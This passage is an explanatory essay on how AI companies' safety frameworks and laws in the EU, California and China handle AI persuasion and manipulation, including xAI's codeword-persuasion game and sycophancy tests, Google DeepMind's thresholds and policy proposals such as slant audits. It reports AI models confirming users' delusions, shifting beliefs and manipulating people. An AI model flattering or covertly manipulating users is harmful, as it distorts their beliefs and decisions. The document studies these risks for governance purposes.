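In May 2026, OpenAI covered persuasion again, this time as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI (2026) explains that it wrote this framework to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach. OpenAI therefore included persuasion to meet a legal duty, and did not restore it to the dangers it had chosen to track.

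OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and it says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before release.

That is a reasonable view of influence operations. Their success depends on how many people they reach, which no test of a model can show in advance, and OpenAI can close the accounts behind them. But investigators who look for offenders won't notice a slant in the answers everyone receives. To find one, they would have to compare versions of the model, which is safer to do before hundreds of millions of people use the new version.

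### What xAI and Anthropic test

xAI tests manipulation with a game called MakeMeSay. Its model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret codeword without saying the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasons that a model that does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion.

A model's skill at tricking a chatbot into saying a word such as "banana" apparently has little to do with its ability to persuade people. Grok 4 won only 13% of these games, yet it raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20.9 points in experiments by Costello and colleagues.

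xAI's tests of flattery are more informative. In simulated conversations, Grok 4.20 confirmed a user's delusions 2% of the time, down from 8% for Grok 4.1. The company classes this as a "loss of control" risk, although the harm would reach users through their beliefs.

Anthropic's safety policy has focused on dangers other than AI influence. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter safeguards than it applied to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' safety tests, links that decision to the model's potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system card for the two models also covers their behaviour as agents, their alignment with human intentions and their welfare. Anthropic has studied influence too, most thoroughly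 in its analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Such research can reveal a problem, but unlike a threshold, it doesn't commit the company to a particular response.

### Biological thresholds and their safeguards

Companies can describe the biological danger much more concretely. Google DeepMind considers a model to have reached the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources carry out one of a set of "reference scenarios" and this is expected to cause severe additional harm. Experts can check at each stage of a scenario whether the model provides anything beyond what a web search does.

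A model reaches OpenAI's second tier if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human intervention.

When a Google DeepMind model crosses a threshold, staff must develop safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying who users are and blocking methods users find to get around refusals. If the model reaches a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body must approve before the model is released.

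On paper, the same procedure applies to manipulation, and Google DeepMind even recommends the same protection against theft of the model, but for different reasons. It argues that defences against some weapons are hard to build, so a stolen model could do great damage. Manipulation, in its view, does harm more slowly and society can defend itself, so very costly security is not justified. Experiments in which lessons and statements of aim reduced chatbots' influence partly support this view, though covert accounts would not state their aim.

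The biggest difference is in how companies act when they are unsure. In 2025 Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the critical level for weapons, though further analysis persuaded the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the earlier warning level, partly because the company had revised its method to reflect real-world harm more closely. Google DeepMind still kept its weapons safeguards in place. After testing the same model for manipulation, the company promised to keep monitoring and to explore further safeguards.

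### Why a threshold for influence is harder to write

Unlike AI influence on beliefs and behaviour, a biological attack has a recognisable end point, and most of the steps towards it are ones that hardly anyone else needs to take. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". An assistant that slightly influenced millions of people each month might do great harm without causing any incident.

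The harm also depends on exposure, which isn't a property of the model. Suppose that one chatbot moves people by 10 points but only 20,000 people ever discuss politics with it, while another moves people by half a point and has 100 million users. The total shifts are

$$20{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 = 50{,}000{,}000$$

The second chatbot has 250 times the total effect, but a test of persuasive ability would flag the first and pass the second. The numbers are invented, and total points moved is a crude measure of harm. A threshold could account for the number of users, but a company doesn't know that number before release. This is the best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring, if the monitoring measures effects on ordinary users as well as looking for culprits.

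A threshold would also catch useful persuasion, which a company can't refuse as easily as it can refuse help with pathogens. A model that got better at talking people out of conspiracy theories would probably move closer to any threshold based on changed beliefs.

Companies could instead restrict particular methods, such as deceit or false urgency. They probably should, since deceit is wrong even when it doesn't influence anyone. But a model could follow such a rule and remain just as influential, because the use of these tactics doesn't reliably predict influence.

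Ethical limits also restrict experiments to small acts, such as persuading people to give away part of a bonus, so anyone concluding that a model could cause severe harm has to extrapolate from those acts to influencing elections. Biologists also test on harmless substitutes, but working with a harmless virus involves many of the same laboratory steps as working with a dangerous one.

### European law

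Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. A technique is banned only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

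A chatbot that secretly exploited a pensioner's fears until she moved her savings into a ruinous fund could meet all these conditions. The chatbots in the shopping experiment probably would not, because choosing the wrong novel is not a significant harm. Political persuasion is harder to classify. A campaign's chatbot that used accurate but one-sided facts might not be manipulative, and it's unclear whether changing one person's vote significantly harms that person. Akbulut and colleagues point out that harms too small to matter to one person may add up to a large harm to society. The Act mentions harm to groups, but someone would still have to prove that the small effects added up.

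According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, ordinary lawful advertising and medical treatment are not harmful manipulation in themselves. This protects useful persuasion better than a limit on persuasive ability would. The drawback is that the ban depends on an outcome, while a developer testing a model before release can mostly observe only the model's behaviour.

A second part of EU law addresses that gap by requiring companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a sample policy, *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), to show what following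 the Code might involve. The sample assigns capability tiers and matching safeguards to each risk, and forecasts when a model may reach the next tier.

Compared with that sample, Google DeepMind has one tier for manipulation and OpenAI has none. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could ask OpenAI to justify the missing tiers. OpenAI would presumably reply that the science isn't ready. This is partly true, but Google DeepMind's experiments show that a company can at least start the work.

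### Rules for chatbots and political messages

Other laws regulate chatbot conversations. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they're talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be children to take a break. China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect in July 2026. In the December 2025 draft, its internet regulator proposed requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibiting providers from making dependence a design goal.

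These rules suit companion chatbots better than political persuasion, because they address long use and emotional attachment. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, stating the chatbot's aim worked but labelling it as AI did not, so there is better evidence for a law that would require campaigns and advertisers to state their chatbots' aims.

California also has a 2019 law against using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or to influence how they vote. More than 20 American states regulate deceptive AI-made content in political advertising, often by requiring a label. EU rules in force since October 2025 require political advertisements to identify their sponsor, whether or not an AI wrote them, which comes closer to disclosing their aim than an AI label does.

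Such rules have been hard to enforce. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it violated the right to free speech. Regulators had more success with an older rule against falsifying a caller's number, which is easier to prove than manipulation. The Federal Communications Commission used it to fine the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for calls in 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in a primary election.

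### Further proposals

Most of these laws act on a single message or conversation. Four other proposals would change the systems that carry the messages.

One policy is to separate advice from advertising, so that sponsors can buy space beside a chatbot's answer but can't affect the answer. This acts on the step where a person makes up their mind. Altman endorsed the principle, at least for hotel rankings, in his conversation with Cowen. The shopping experiment suggests that it would work, because a chatbot told to promote sponsored books steered far more people to them than placement did. The main objection is that advertising pays for free access, and sponsors would presumably pay more for persuasive answers than for a box at the side. Free speech is less of an obstacle here than in politics, since American courts allow more regulation of commercial speech.

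Outside audits of political slant would address the last step, where small effects either cancel out or add up. An auditor could ask a model the same question about politicians from opposing parties and compare the answers. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude from the Reddit comments that disclosure rules alone can't deal with AI systems that present themselves as having authority they lack, and that auditors should examine how these systems make themselves seem credible.

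Neutrality is hard to define. If a model rejects the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, most academic economists would call the answer accurate, but some voters would call it biased. A government with the power to punish slanted answers could also use it to punish accurate ones, and in the United States an order to rewrite a model's political answers would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Auditors could avoid much of this problem by publishing their results and letting users decide, but their standard questions would still miss slants that appear only in real conversations.

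Researchers could study those real conversations if companies gave them access to usage data. The data would show how many people encounter a slant and how often, which matters most for interpreting the tiny effect Kalla found, though access would not directly reduce influence. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, and a similar right could cover chatbots. The strongest objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses and affairs, and removing their names may not be enough to hide who they are. It would be safer to let outsiders choose the questions while the company's systems do the counting and release only totals. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations used similar automated rating, but Anthropic also chose the questions.

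Identity checks for social media accounts work at the first stage, by limiting reach. If each account had to belong to a different real person, one operator could no longer pose as many independent people. Altman has a stake in this idea because he co-founded World, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Checks would make a swarm of accounts more expensive to run, but an operator could still rent verified accounts, and a verified person could still post text from a chatbot.

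They would also endanger people who need to speak anonymously, such as dissidents and employees who report wrongdoing. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), so a compulsory scheme would be vulnerable to legal challenge there. A voluntary scheme could show readers how many accounts supporting a claim belong to verified people, without revealing who they are. It would have no effect on a slanted AI assistant, which doesn't need fake accounts to reach its users.
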